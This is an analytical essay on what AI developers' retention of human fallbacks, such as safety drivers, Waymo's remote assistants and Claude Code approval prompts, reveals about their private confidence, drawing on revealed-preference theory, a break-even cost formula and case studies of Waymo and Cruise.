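# What developers' retention of human fallbacks reveals about their private confidence in AI systems

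## Human fallbacks and what they can show about a developer's beliefs

A human fallback is a person whom a company keeps available to check, correct or replace an AI system's work while the system is in use. Such fallbacks are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that do long tasks, cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. A company that trusted its system completely would seem to have no reason to pay for these people. An outsider might therefore learn more about how reliable a developer thinks its product is from the fallbacks it keeps than from its advertising.

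Fallbacks differ in where the person is and when the person acts. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and can take over at once. Uber had one in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, a case the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish discusses in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Other people help from a distance. The robotaxi company Waymo has about seventy remote assistants for three thousand cars, and they advise the cars without taking over the driving. A person can also approve a system's actions before they take effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default required its user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Other checks happen afterward, too late to undo a collision but in time to prevent another. When safety drivers took control of Waymo's test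 cars in 2019, the company later simulated what each car would have done without them, as Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*.

### Reliability, confidence and claims

A developer's private confidence in a system is how reliable the developer believes the system to be. Outsiders cannot observe this belief directly, and it can differ both from how reliable the system is and from how reliable the developer says it is.

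Some AI systems have a public record of their actual reliability. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate is for cars supported by remote assistants, and nobody has published the rate for the car alone. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* describes how researchers build such benchmarks by matching police-reported crashes and state mileage data to the vehicles, roads and locations in which Waymo operates.

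Public claims can serve purposes other than reporting what a developer believes, and a single statement can express both confidence and caution. Elish quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2015 that Tesla's Autosteer software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off". In the same statement, he told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Private confidence is hard to define for a company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* points out that institutions lack mental states, so their preferences can only be reconstructed from their choices. A developer's engineers may also expect one failure rate and its lawyers another. "Private confidence" is best read as the failure rate that the people who set staffing levels act on.

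### Revealed preference

Inferring a developer's beliefs from its staffing is an example of revealed preference, which means working out what someone wants or believes from choices that involve giving something up. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938. Economists had long explained choices by the pleasure or utility that people expected, which nobody could measure. Samuelson wanted to define preference through choice alone, without referring to mental states. His method needs many observations of one person. If we record what she buys at various prices and incomes, and make some basic assumptions about consistency, we can rule out some of what she might buy under other budgets.

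The best-known consistency assumption is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone chooses X when Y is available, she should not choose Y over X from any other set of options that includes both. The availability condition matters for human fallbacks because a company legally required to keep a driver has no driverless option to reject, so keeping the driver reveals nothing about what the company believes.

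Philosophers and economists have since criticized the idea of revealed preference. Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called it unclear and wanted to abandon it. One reason, which he gives in his later chapter *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), is that preferences, as economists use the term, determine choices only together with beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain likely, or he may think it unlikely but be wearing an expensive suit.

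In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski (2004) uses the example of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. But suppose a purely selfish proposer has $100 to share and believes that an offer of c dollars has a c/(100 − c) chance of acceptance, up to certainty at an even split. His expected payoff is (100 − c) × c/(100 − c), or c, so he raises his offer to $50. A proposer who cares equally about both players and has the same expectations also offers $50. Manski combines two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations, and four of the six combinations produce an even split, so an observer cannot tell from the offer alone which kind of proposer made it.

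Economists usually get around this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people know the true odds and their choices reveal only what they want. Manski finds the assumption implausible because people forming expectations have the same finite data and the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. For AI developers it would also beg the question, because assuming that a developer knows its system's true failure rate means assuming that its private confidence matches the system's actual reliability.

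Manski's own remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. Samuelson's original setting suggests also observing the same chooser at different prices. A developer that keeps safety drivers in one city but drops them in another with the same laws and wages reveals more about its beliefs than one that does the same thing everywhere. Manski warns that researchers rarely get such data on a single chooser.

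### When a human fallback pays for itself

One can make the entanglement of beliefs and stakes exact. Let c be the cost of the fallback per hour or per task, p the failure rate without it, L the loss that each failure brings to the developer, and e the share of failures that the human prevents. Without the human, the developer expects to lose p × L. With the human it pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − e). Keeping the human is cheaper when

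c < p × L × e

and the break-even failure rate, at which the two options cost the same, is c/(L × e).

An earlier version of the rule comes from a legal case about a human fallback. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because the barge's attendant was ashore. The barge broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, 21 hours after the attendant had left, drifted against a tanker whose propeller punctured its hull, and sank. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions, with liability if B < PL. He also considered e, though he gave it no symbol. He reasoned that the attendant would not have kept the barge at its mooring, because the men who had checked the ropes would have ignored his protests. But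 the attendant would have found the leak and called to two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have saved the barge.

The developer's L differs from Hand's in an important way, because it includes only the part of the injury that falls on the developer rather than the injury to everyone.

Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour and prevents 80% of serious crashes, each of which would cost the developer $10 million. (All three numbers are illustrative.) The driver's wage equals the expected savings if the car would otherwise have 30/(10,000,000 × 0.8) serious crashes per hour, or one per 267,000 hours. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that is one per 4 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is equivalent to one serious-injury crash per 4.8 million miles, so on these numbers a company should start to consider removing the driver when its car is roughly as safe as an ordinary motorist.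 At Waymo's own reported rate, the driver would cost $30 an hour and save about $1.20 an hour in expected losses.

The answer moves a long way with the assumptions:

| Loss to the developer per serious crash | Share the driver prevents | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | one per 400,000 miles |
| $10 million | 20% | one per 1 million miles |
| $10 million | 80% | one per 4 million miles |
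| $1 billion | 80% | one per 400 million miles |

The last row is plausible, since a single bad crash could end a company's whole programme. A developer that fears this could believe its car is several times safer than any human driver and still keep someone behind the wheel.

Uncertainty also favors keeping the driver. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its car has one serious crash per 40 million miles, ten times better than the break-even rate in the $10 million case, but sees a 10% chance that the rate is one per 250,000. Its expected rate is then about one per 2.4 million miles, which is worse than the break-even rate of one per 4 million, so it should keep the driver. Doubts of that size are also hard to remove. Even a fleet with no serious crashes needs about 12 million miles before it can exclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate worse than one per 4 million.

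The presence of a safety driver is weak evidence that a developer has low confidence in its system. It implies only that the developer expects a failure rate above some threshold, which can be very low.

Removing the driver is more informative, because it implies that the developer expects a crash rate below that threshold. Removal can be a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a belief because it would be too expensive for someone who did not hold that belief, but only if the developer bears the expense. If insurers, customers or victims bear nine tenths of a $10 million loss, the developer loses only $1 million, as in the first row of the table. Removing the driver then shows only that the developer expects fewer than one serious crash per 400,000 miles, a threshold about twelve times Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers.

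### How much the human prevents

The 80% in the example was generous. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are poor supervisors of machines that mostly work. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Manual skill also decays without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice when the alarm sounds, which is when something unusual is wrong and the task is hardest. A deeper problem is that if the company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She noted that requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers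 without noticing what they are.

Her argument implies that e depends on p. As failures become rarer, the human is less practiced and less attentive when one occurs, so the value of the fallback falls faster than the failure rate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training operators. A company that keeps its safety drivers but cuts their training is probably not relying on them to prevent much.

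Measurements of e are scarce, and they disagree. Schwall and colleagues offer one of the few for cars. They counted 47 actual or simulated contacts between a Waymo car and another object or person over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Eighteen of the contacts happened, and the other 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. That puts e at about 62%, and the eight most severe events split in nearly the same proportion. The estimate depends on Waymo's own models of how other road users would have reacted. In most of the 18 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which the operator could do little to prevent.

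In the same data, more than 99.9% of takeovers showed no contact in the simulation, so an intervention rate (how often a human steps in per mile or per task) mostly measures caution.

The figures for software are much worse. Anthropic tested how users handled approval prompts in Claude Code by replacing one prompt in a session with a clearly dangerous command. According to the software vendor Hyrax's account of the results, users caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while an automated classifier blocked 89% throughout. Users looked harder at the agent's plans than at its individual requests, rejecting 39% of the plans and only 3% of the requests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who were confident while they missed silent defects. They had run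 generic checks that produced no evidence about those defects.

Suppose a prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, which costs 25 cents at $90 an hour, and a dangerous command does $1,000 of damage. If people caught 89% of dangerous commands, the prompts would pay for themselves as long as at least one command in about 3,600 was dangerous. If they caught only 13.6%, at least one in about 540 would have to be dangerous. It can therefore make sense to remove a weak check while the system is still fairly unreliable. Users also pay for the check and probably suffer most of the damage, so the decision to keep or remove it is even weaker evidence of Anthropic's own beliefs.

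None of these values for e can safely be applied to another setting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, notes that most research on human oversight is conceptual or relies on artificial verification tasks, and that research on what people do in real settings is only beginning.

The amount of review that a system needs is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second made its mistakes in places where a reviewer would know to look. An outsider who saw only how much review each system needed would have guessed that the gap in accuracy was much larger.

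### Other reasons to keep people

A developer may keep people for reasons that have little to do with failures they would prevent.

- Law. A rule may require a human or fix responsibility on one. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.
- Insurers. An insurer may refuse cover without a human on duty, or charge more for it. The staffing then reflects the insurer's estimate of the risk, which may rest on less information than the developer's.
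- Partners. A customer or supplier can write the human into a contract. The barge in Hand's case came with an attendant because the charter included one.
- Training data. Every correction is a lesson. Waymo analysed each takeover, used it to develop and test changes to the software where the simulation showed room for improvement, and added it to a library of test scenarios. By early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and in 5% to 10% of them nobody sat behind the wheel. The company plainly trusted its cars alone in some conditions while it went on paying operators for most rides.
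- Customer comfort. Bainbridge expected people to stay in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without them. She added a duller reason, that some tasks are not worth the cost of automating.
- Someone to blame.

Elish's work is about the last of these. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Her older cases are the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Early coverage of Three Mile Island blamed the operators, although their control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know.

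Soon after the Uber crash in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The driver had been looking down, which is roughly what Bainbridge's account would lead us to expect of someone whose job is to watch a car drive itself.

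Elish allows that crumple zones can arise by accident, and she writes more about public perceptions of blame than about legal liability. But for a developer that anticipates the effect, a human is worth keeping if c < p × L − p × (1 − e) × M, where M is the developer's loss per failure when there is a human to take the blame. When M equals L, this reduces to the earlier rule. When M is smaller, even a driver who prevents no crashes can be worth keeping, and outsiders can't distinguish that driver from one who does prevent them. For example, with L at $10 million, M at $6 million and e at zero, a $30-an-hour driver breaks even at one serious crash per 2 million miles.

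### Removing people without confidence

Developers may also remove a fallback for reasons other than confidence in the system. The simplest is that a company short of cash may cut c today and accept a larger expected loss later, especially if it may go out of business before the loss occurs. Removing the human also attracts publicity, as Tesla found with its safety monitors in Austin. If that publicity raises the share price or brings in customers, the gain can outweigh the expected loss, even when p is high enough to worry the engineers.

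A developer may also drop its review queue (the outputs waiting for a human to check) because volume has made review ineffective, without changing its estimate of p. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review their actions. Reviewers start to trust the output by default, tire of repeated requests and approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge at all. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

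A low e can also lead a developer to remove people. Elish reports that Google's self-driving project changed its focus after deciding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which the car does all the driving except in the most difficult moments, when it needs a human to take over at short notice. Google had concluded that the human would not be ready, without having concluded that the car was.

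Anthropic's reasons for changing Claude Code in August 2026 were similar in part. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users approved 97% of permission prompts, that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure tested, and that business customers who used it shipped about 25% more code changes. The company clearly had some confidence in the automated reviewer that replaced the prompts, which it had tested against people. But removing the prompts is poor evidence of how far it trusted the programming agent itself.

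## Waymo: about seventy remote assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo took the drivers out of its robotaxis but still pays people to assist the cars remotely. The fullest account of their work is Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. They served over 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week.

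On the day of the letter, Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo denies that anyone operates its cars remotely. What we can infer about Waymo's private confidence from its 70 agents depends on which failures they are there to prevent.

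### How a car asks for help

A car requests help when it meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane or a traffic light without power, and may do so even if it could confidently proceed. Software matches the request with a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question. The agent reviews the situation and replies, on average within "a matter of seconds", then returns to a common pool to take a request from any other car. The car controls its own driving throughout and usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

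Agents answer simple questions, such as whether the cabin is empty or clean, and yes-or-no questions about something in the road. In harder cases, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car's software is supposed to reject the path if it's unsafe. McNamara points to a video in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a bicyclist was about to cross it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space, then followed the suggestion to merge back into the road.

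Nobody watches the cars between requests. This avoids the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, but agents also can't catch a mistake that the car hasn't noticed. They are too slow to prevent most collisions. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from the American centers and 250 from abroad, and the agent needs seconds to respond. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second. McNamara writes that Waymo did not design the requests for real-time collision avoidance. So the agents are weak evidence of how often Waymo expects its cars to crash, and better evidence of how often it expects them to be confused or stuck.

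The 70 include a more senior group, the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and riders, arrange towing and collect data for regulators. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. The team can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. This is the closest Waymo comes to remote driving, and as of February nobody had used it outside training. A company that runs thousands of cars needs some people to respond to crashes, even very rare ones, so part of the headcount would remain however good the software became.

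### What the headcount allows

Waymo does not publish how often its cars send requests, but the number of agents limits how many they can handle. By this reference's own arithmetic, seventy agents on duty around the clock supply about 42.3 million seconds of attention a week. Over 4 million miles a week, that is 10.6 agent-seconds per mile. If a request takes h seconds of an agent's time and agents are busy for a share u of their shift, they can handle at most one request every h/(10.6 × u) miles.

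| Agent time per request | Share of time busy | Requests the agents could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | one half | one per 1.9 miles |
| 30 seconds | one half | one per 5.7 miles |
| 60 seconds | one quarter | one per 23 miles |

Nobody outside Waymo knows which row is closest. The cars may send more requests than agents can handle, because a question that a car resolves first may take no human time. They may also send far fewer, because agents spend time on crashes and tow trucks. Headcount therefore sets only an upper limit on the intervention rate. Seventy agents could support cars that need help every couple of miles, much as those of Waymo's former rival Cruise did, or cars that need it about a tenth as often.

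The headcount does show that the fallback is cheap. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for a safety driver, which is probably too high for the Philippines, 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile costs about 9 cents. A safety driver in a car that averages 15 miles an hour costs $2 a mile. If sending a crew to recover a stranded car costs $100, the agents pay for themselves by avoiding one such trip about every 1,100 miles, even if they never prevent a crash.

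California publishes data on stopped robotaxis, and its Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the services, expanded that reporting in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which remote staff helped a Waymo car. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. If a fifth of those stops would otherwise have needed a recovery crew, the agents would roughly cover their cost on the assumptions above. A company could therefore keep the agents to avoid recovery costs, even if it were extremely confident that its cars won't hurt anyone.

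The stops also take up surprisingly little of the agents' time. California had one every 49 seconds, so if each took an agent five minutes, about six agents would be busy on average. The rest of the work must come from other states, crashes and requests that never lead to a reported stop, unless much of the team is waiting, which may well be what Waymo pays many of them to do.

### Is the number of requests "material"?

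Markey had asked how often the cars request help. McNamara replied that the raw number "is not material to understanding the performance" of the driving system. He argued that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that they send requests even when they could proceed.

A cautious car that constantly requests help may be safer than a reckless one that never does, so ranking companies by requests per mile could put them in the wrong order. Waymo's safety drivers were similarly cautious in 2019, when nearly all their takeovers came when no collision was imminent.

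But McNamara's other answers suggest that the request rate is useful. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and uses projected trips and miles to decide how many agents it needs. He writes that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that staffing will change as the rate keeps falling. He also declines to give the figures because they would offer competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress". If so, regulators could also use them to assess that progress.

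These positions are easier to reconcile than they look. One count says little when companies set different thresholds for asking, whereas the trend within one company says a good deal as long as its threshold stays put. So McNamara's argument works against a league table of companies, but it doesn't justify withholding the trend. It works even less well against the other half of Markey's question, which was what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would leave out exactly the requests that McNamara considers uninformative, and Waymo withheld it too. (So did the others: Markey's later report, as School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* relates, found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff intervene.)

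The California data allow a rough test of the claimed improvement. McNamara wrote that requests do not grow "in a 1-1 ratio" with miles. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's miles in the state grew by 18%, and Hubbard finds 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so stops grew in proportion to miles. The data available to outsiders therefore don't show the improvement McNamara expected, but they don't refute him either. A stop is only one possible result of a request, and two quarters is a short period, during which Waymo also brought its cars back to freeways after a pause.

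Over the same two quarters, reported collisions, including minor contact, fell from 291 to 201, or from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, while the need for help stayed the same. On this evidence, Waymo is right that a count of human interventions is a poor measure of safety.

### The San Francisco power cut

Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars because few of the cars need help at the same time. If 35 agents are busy on average and requests arrive independently, the number busy will usually stay between about 23 and 47 and almost never reach 70. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and requests were no longer independent because the outage affected many cars at once.

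Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first requested confirmation from an agent that it was safe to proceed. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars handled the outage for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual volume and responses slowed. Cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

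Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The head of the emergency department told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

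The filing also qualifies McNamara's claim, made less than three weeks later, that cars resolve most requests themselves. Waymo told the commission that at dark traffic lights, cars "wait until their requests are addressed" by agents. Both statements can be true, because cars can resolve most requests themselves and still need a human for one type. An outsider who knew only the average across all requests would not have predicted how the power cut would affect the cars.

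At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed just over 7,000 dark traffic lights in the whole day. A queue still formed, so probably either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or many agents were busy with other cities or not qualified for this type of question. Waymo may also have had fewer people on duty in December than in February. The queue makes the more generous rows of the table above harder to believe.

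Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, so someone needed to move them in the right order. That is difficult when each agent helps one car at a time.

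Waymo said it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now "refining them to match our current scale". By its own account, then, the company was keeping a human check from a time when it had less experience with its cars. Staffing and procedures can lag behind a company's beliefs, so an outsider who judged Waymo's confidence by the check would have learned how confident it used to be.

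After the power cut, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood urged Waymo to hire more agents, but the fixes Waymo described publicly were mostly ways for its cars to request help less often. A Waymo product director said the company can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, and in that case "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (Axios, 2026) reported the same lesson, that a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without an answer. This is decent but not clean evidence that Waymo trusts its cars at dark traffic lights, because the check had also become far more burdensome. That raised c in the break-even rule, so Waymo might have dropped the check even if its estimate of p had not changed.

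It took some pressure to get the numbers from Waymo. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January, the company's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the figure three weeks later. In August, the same commission approved Waymo's expansion in California after the company had supplied more information about rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

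### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistants answered too late during the power cut, and in Austin, Texas, one answered promptly enough but incorrectly. Austin's school district had reported Waymo cars repeatedly passing school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in Texas. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update in December 2025, but the incidents continued.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus, and the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered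 "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

The car had done the right thing until a person advised it, so e, the share of failures that the human prevents, was negative here. The car's ability to reject advice did not help. Software can refuse a path that runs into a bicyclist because it detects the bicyclist, but it has much less reason to overrule the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

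Waymo has not published its error rate, and one wrong answer is not enough to estimate it. McNamara's letter describes tests for each type of request, immediate decertification for mistakes, and an outside audit of the program. According to the letter, Waymo also judges agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict. The agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, so the case does not support the specific concern about staff in the Philippines.

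Waymo also had a fallback in Austin that it chose not to use. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* recounts that the school district asked the company to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo may have believed that its software update would be enough, or it may have expected more violations and judged them cheaper than the drivers, since passing a bus without hitting anyone costs a company little. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further incident on 25 March.

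### The crash record and the growing fleet

Neither case involved an injury caused by a Waymo car, and the company's crash record remains very good. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about 57 crashes with serious injuries or worse over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, and a sixteenth of that is three or four. Such a small count leaves the exact ratio uncertain, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for four observed crashes is about ten, less than a fifth of 57.

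The advantage has held as the fleet has grown. McNamara's letter reported a 90% reduction in serious crashes over the first 127 million miles, and the more recent figure of sixteen times fewer is a reduction of about 94%. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the newer figures.

Waymo's crash record does not suggest that its cars would be unsafe without its 70 agents, but the cars cannot always manage without help, as became clear on 20 December. Waymo removed the driver in the expectation that crashes would be rare, and so far they have been. It keeps the agents because of a different, more ordinary problem, which growth has not solved. As the company spread to 15 American cities, its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*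 (2026).

Waymo also trusts its cars more in some cities than in others. Carscoops reported that its first cars in Munich would not drive themselves. Comparing Munich with cities where Waymo's cars do drive themselves is close to what Samuelson's method calls for, although German law and unfamiliar roads could also explain the difference.

The fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, when *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported that the company also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. No newer headcount for the agents appears to be public. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars at the San Francisco hearing in March. Two weeks earlier, the company had published the staff and fleet numbers in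 *Advice, not control* (2026), which work out to about 43 cars per agent.

At that staffing ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars with 200 agents on duty, it will have less than half as much agent time per mile as in February 2026, assuming each car drives as far as before. That could mean that the cars need less help, or that the agents have less spare capacity for the next power cut. Response times would help distinguish the two, but Waymo has so far given only an average, in "seconds".

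## Cruise: remote help every few miles

Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until California suspended its driverless permit in October 2023. General Motors had bought a majority of the company in 2016, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. In its January 2023 annual report, GM described Cruise's goal as delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible" while safety remained "the gating metric" (quoted in the investigation that Cruise (2024) later published). Cruise had 70 cars in San Francisco at the end of 2022 and about 200 ten months later, half of its total fleet of 400 (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*).

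The public first learned how many people supported these cars in November 2023, after the suspension, when The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles. The Times attributed the intervention rate to two people familiar with the company's operations, according to the passage quoted in intercst's forum post *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*.

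Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that people were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time. He wrote that the newspaper's figure was how often cars opened a request, and that the cars resolved many requests before a human looked. A spokesperson then told CNBC that cars requested help every four to five miles, that staff answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds, and that Cruise had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces most of the exchange.

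Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* concluded that "autonomous" machines still need human supervision. How much they need is less clear, since one and a half workers per car is 22 to 30 times as many as one assistant per 15 to 20 cars.

### Different workers and different events

Both figures can be right, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
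|---|---|
| 1.5 workers per vehicle | All operations staff, divided by all 400 cars |
| One assistant per 15–20 cars | Remote assistants on duty, for driverless cars on the road |
| Every 2.5–5 miles, or every 4–5 | Requests, including those a car resolves itself |
| 2–4% of the time | Driving time with a request open |

At 1.5 workers per vehicle, Cruise's 400 cars had about 600 workers. Vogt believed this included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Mathews adds that Cruise's center in Scottsdale, Arizona, also housed customer service, incident managers and roadside dispatch. If all 400 cars had been driving at once, Cruise would have needed 20 to 27 remote assistants on duty. Assistants worked 40 hours a week and the control room never closed, so keeping one on duty at all times took 4.2 people. Cruise would therefore have needed 84 to 112 assistants in total, less than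 a fifth of the 600.

A staffing figure is hard to interpret without its unit, and even the number of cars is disputable. Cruise recalled 950 driving systems after the crash, and dividing 600 workers by 950 gives about 0.6 workers per vehicle.

The low end of the newspaper's range, 2.5 miles, remains unexplained. The Scottsdale staff also monitored cars with human drivers, so the two sources' figures may cover more than the driverless fleet. Cruise, like Waymo later, did not say how many requests ended with a person changing what the car did.

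### How busy the assistants were

An assistant who covers 15 cars, each needing help 2% of the time, is busy 30% of the time. With 20 cars at 4%, that rises to 80%. These are upper limits, since a request may be open before anyone looks at it. At 15 miles an hour, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to drive four to five miles, so needing help 2–4% of the time works out to 19 to 48 seconds per request. That fits Vogt's description of many quick confirmations and a few longer problems.

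Assistants who were busy 80% of the time probably could not have answered as fast as Cruise reported. If 20 of them shared one queue and requests took 30 seconds on average, about one request in six would wait longer than three seconds, by the standard formula for call centers. If they were busy 60% of the time, only about one in 100 would. Cruise must therefore have been paying for a lot of idle time. Vogt said the company was "intentionally over staffed" to handle local bursts of requests, and he expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car.

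The same formula supports him. The table assumes that each car needs help 3% of the time and that Cruise wants to answer 98% of requests within three seconds.

| Cars on the road | Average number needing help | Assistants required | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 400 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 120 | 137 | 29 |

The cars are equally reliable in every row, and the staffing ratio rises from 8 to 29 cars per agent only because the fleet grows. An outsider who saw just the ratio might think the software had become much more reliable. Fleet size explains part, but not all, of the gap between Waymo's 43 cars per agent and Cruise's 15 to 20.

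### Cost and the claim of autonomy

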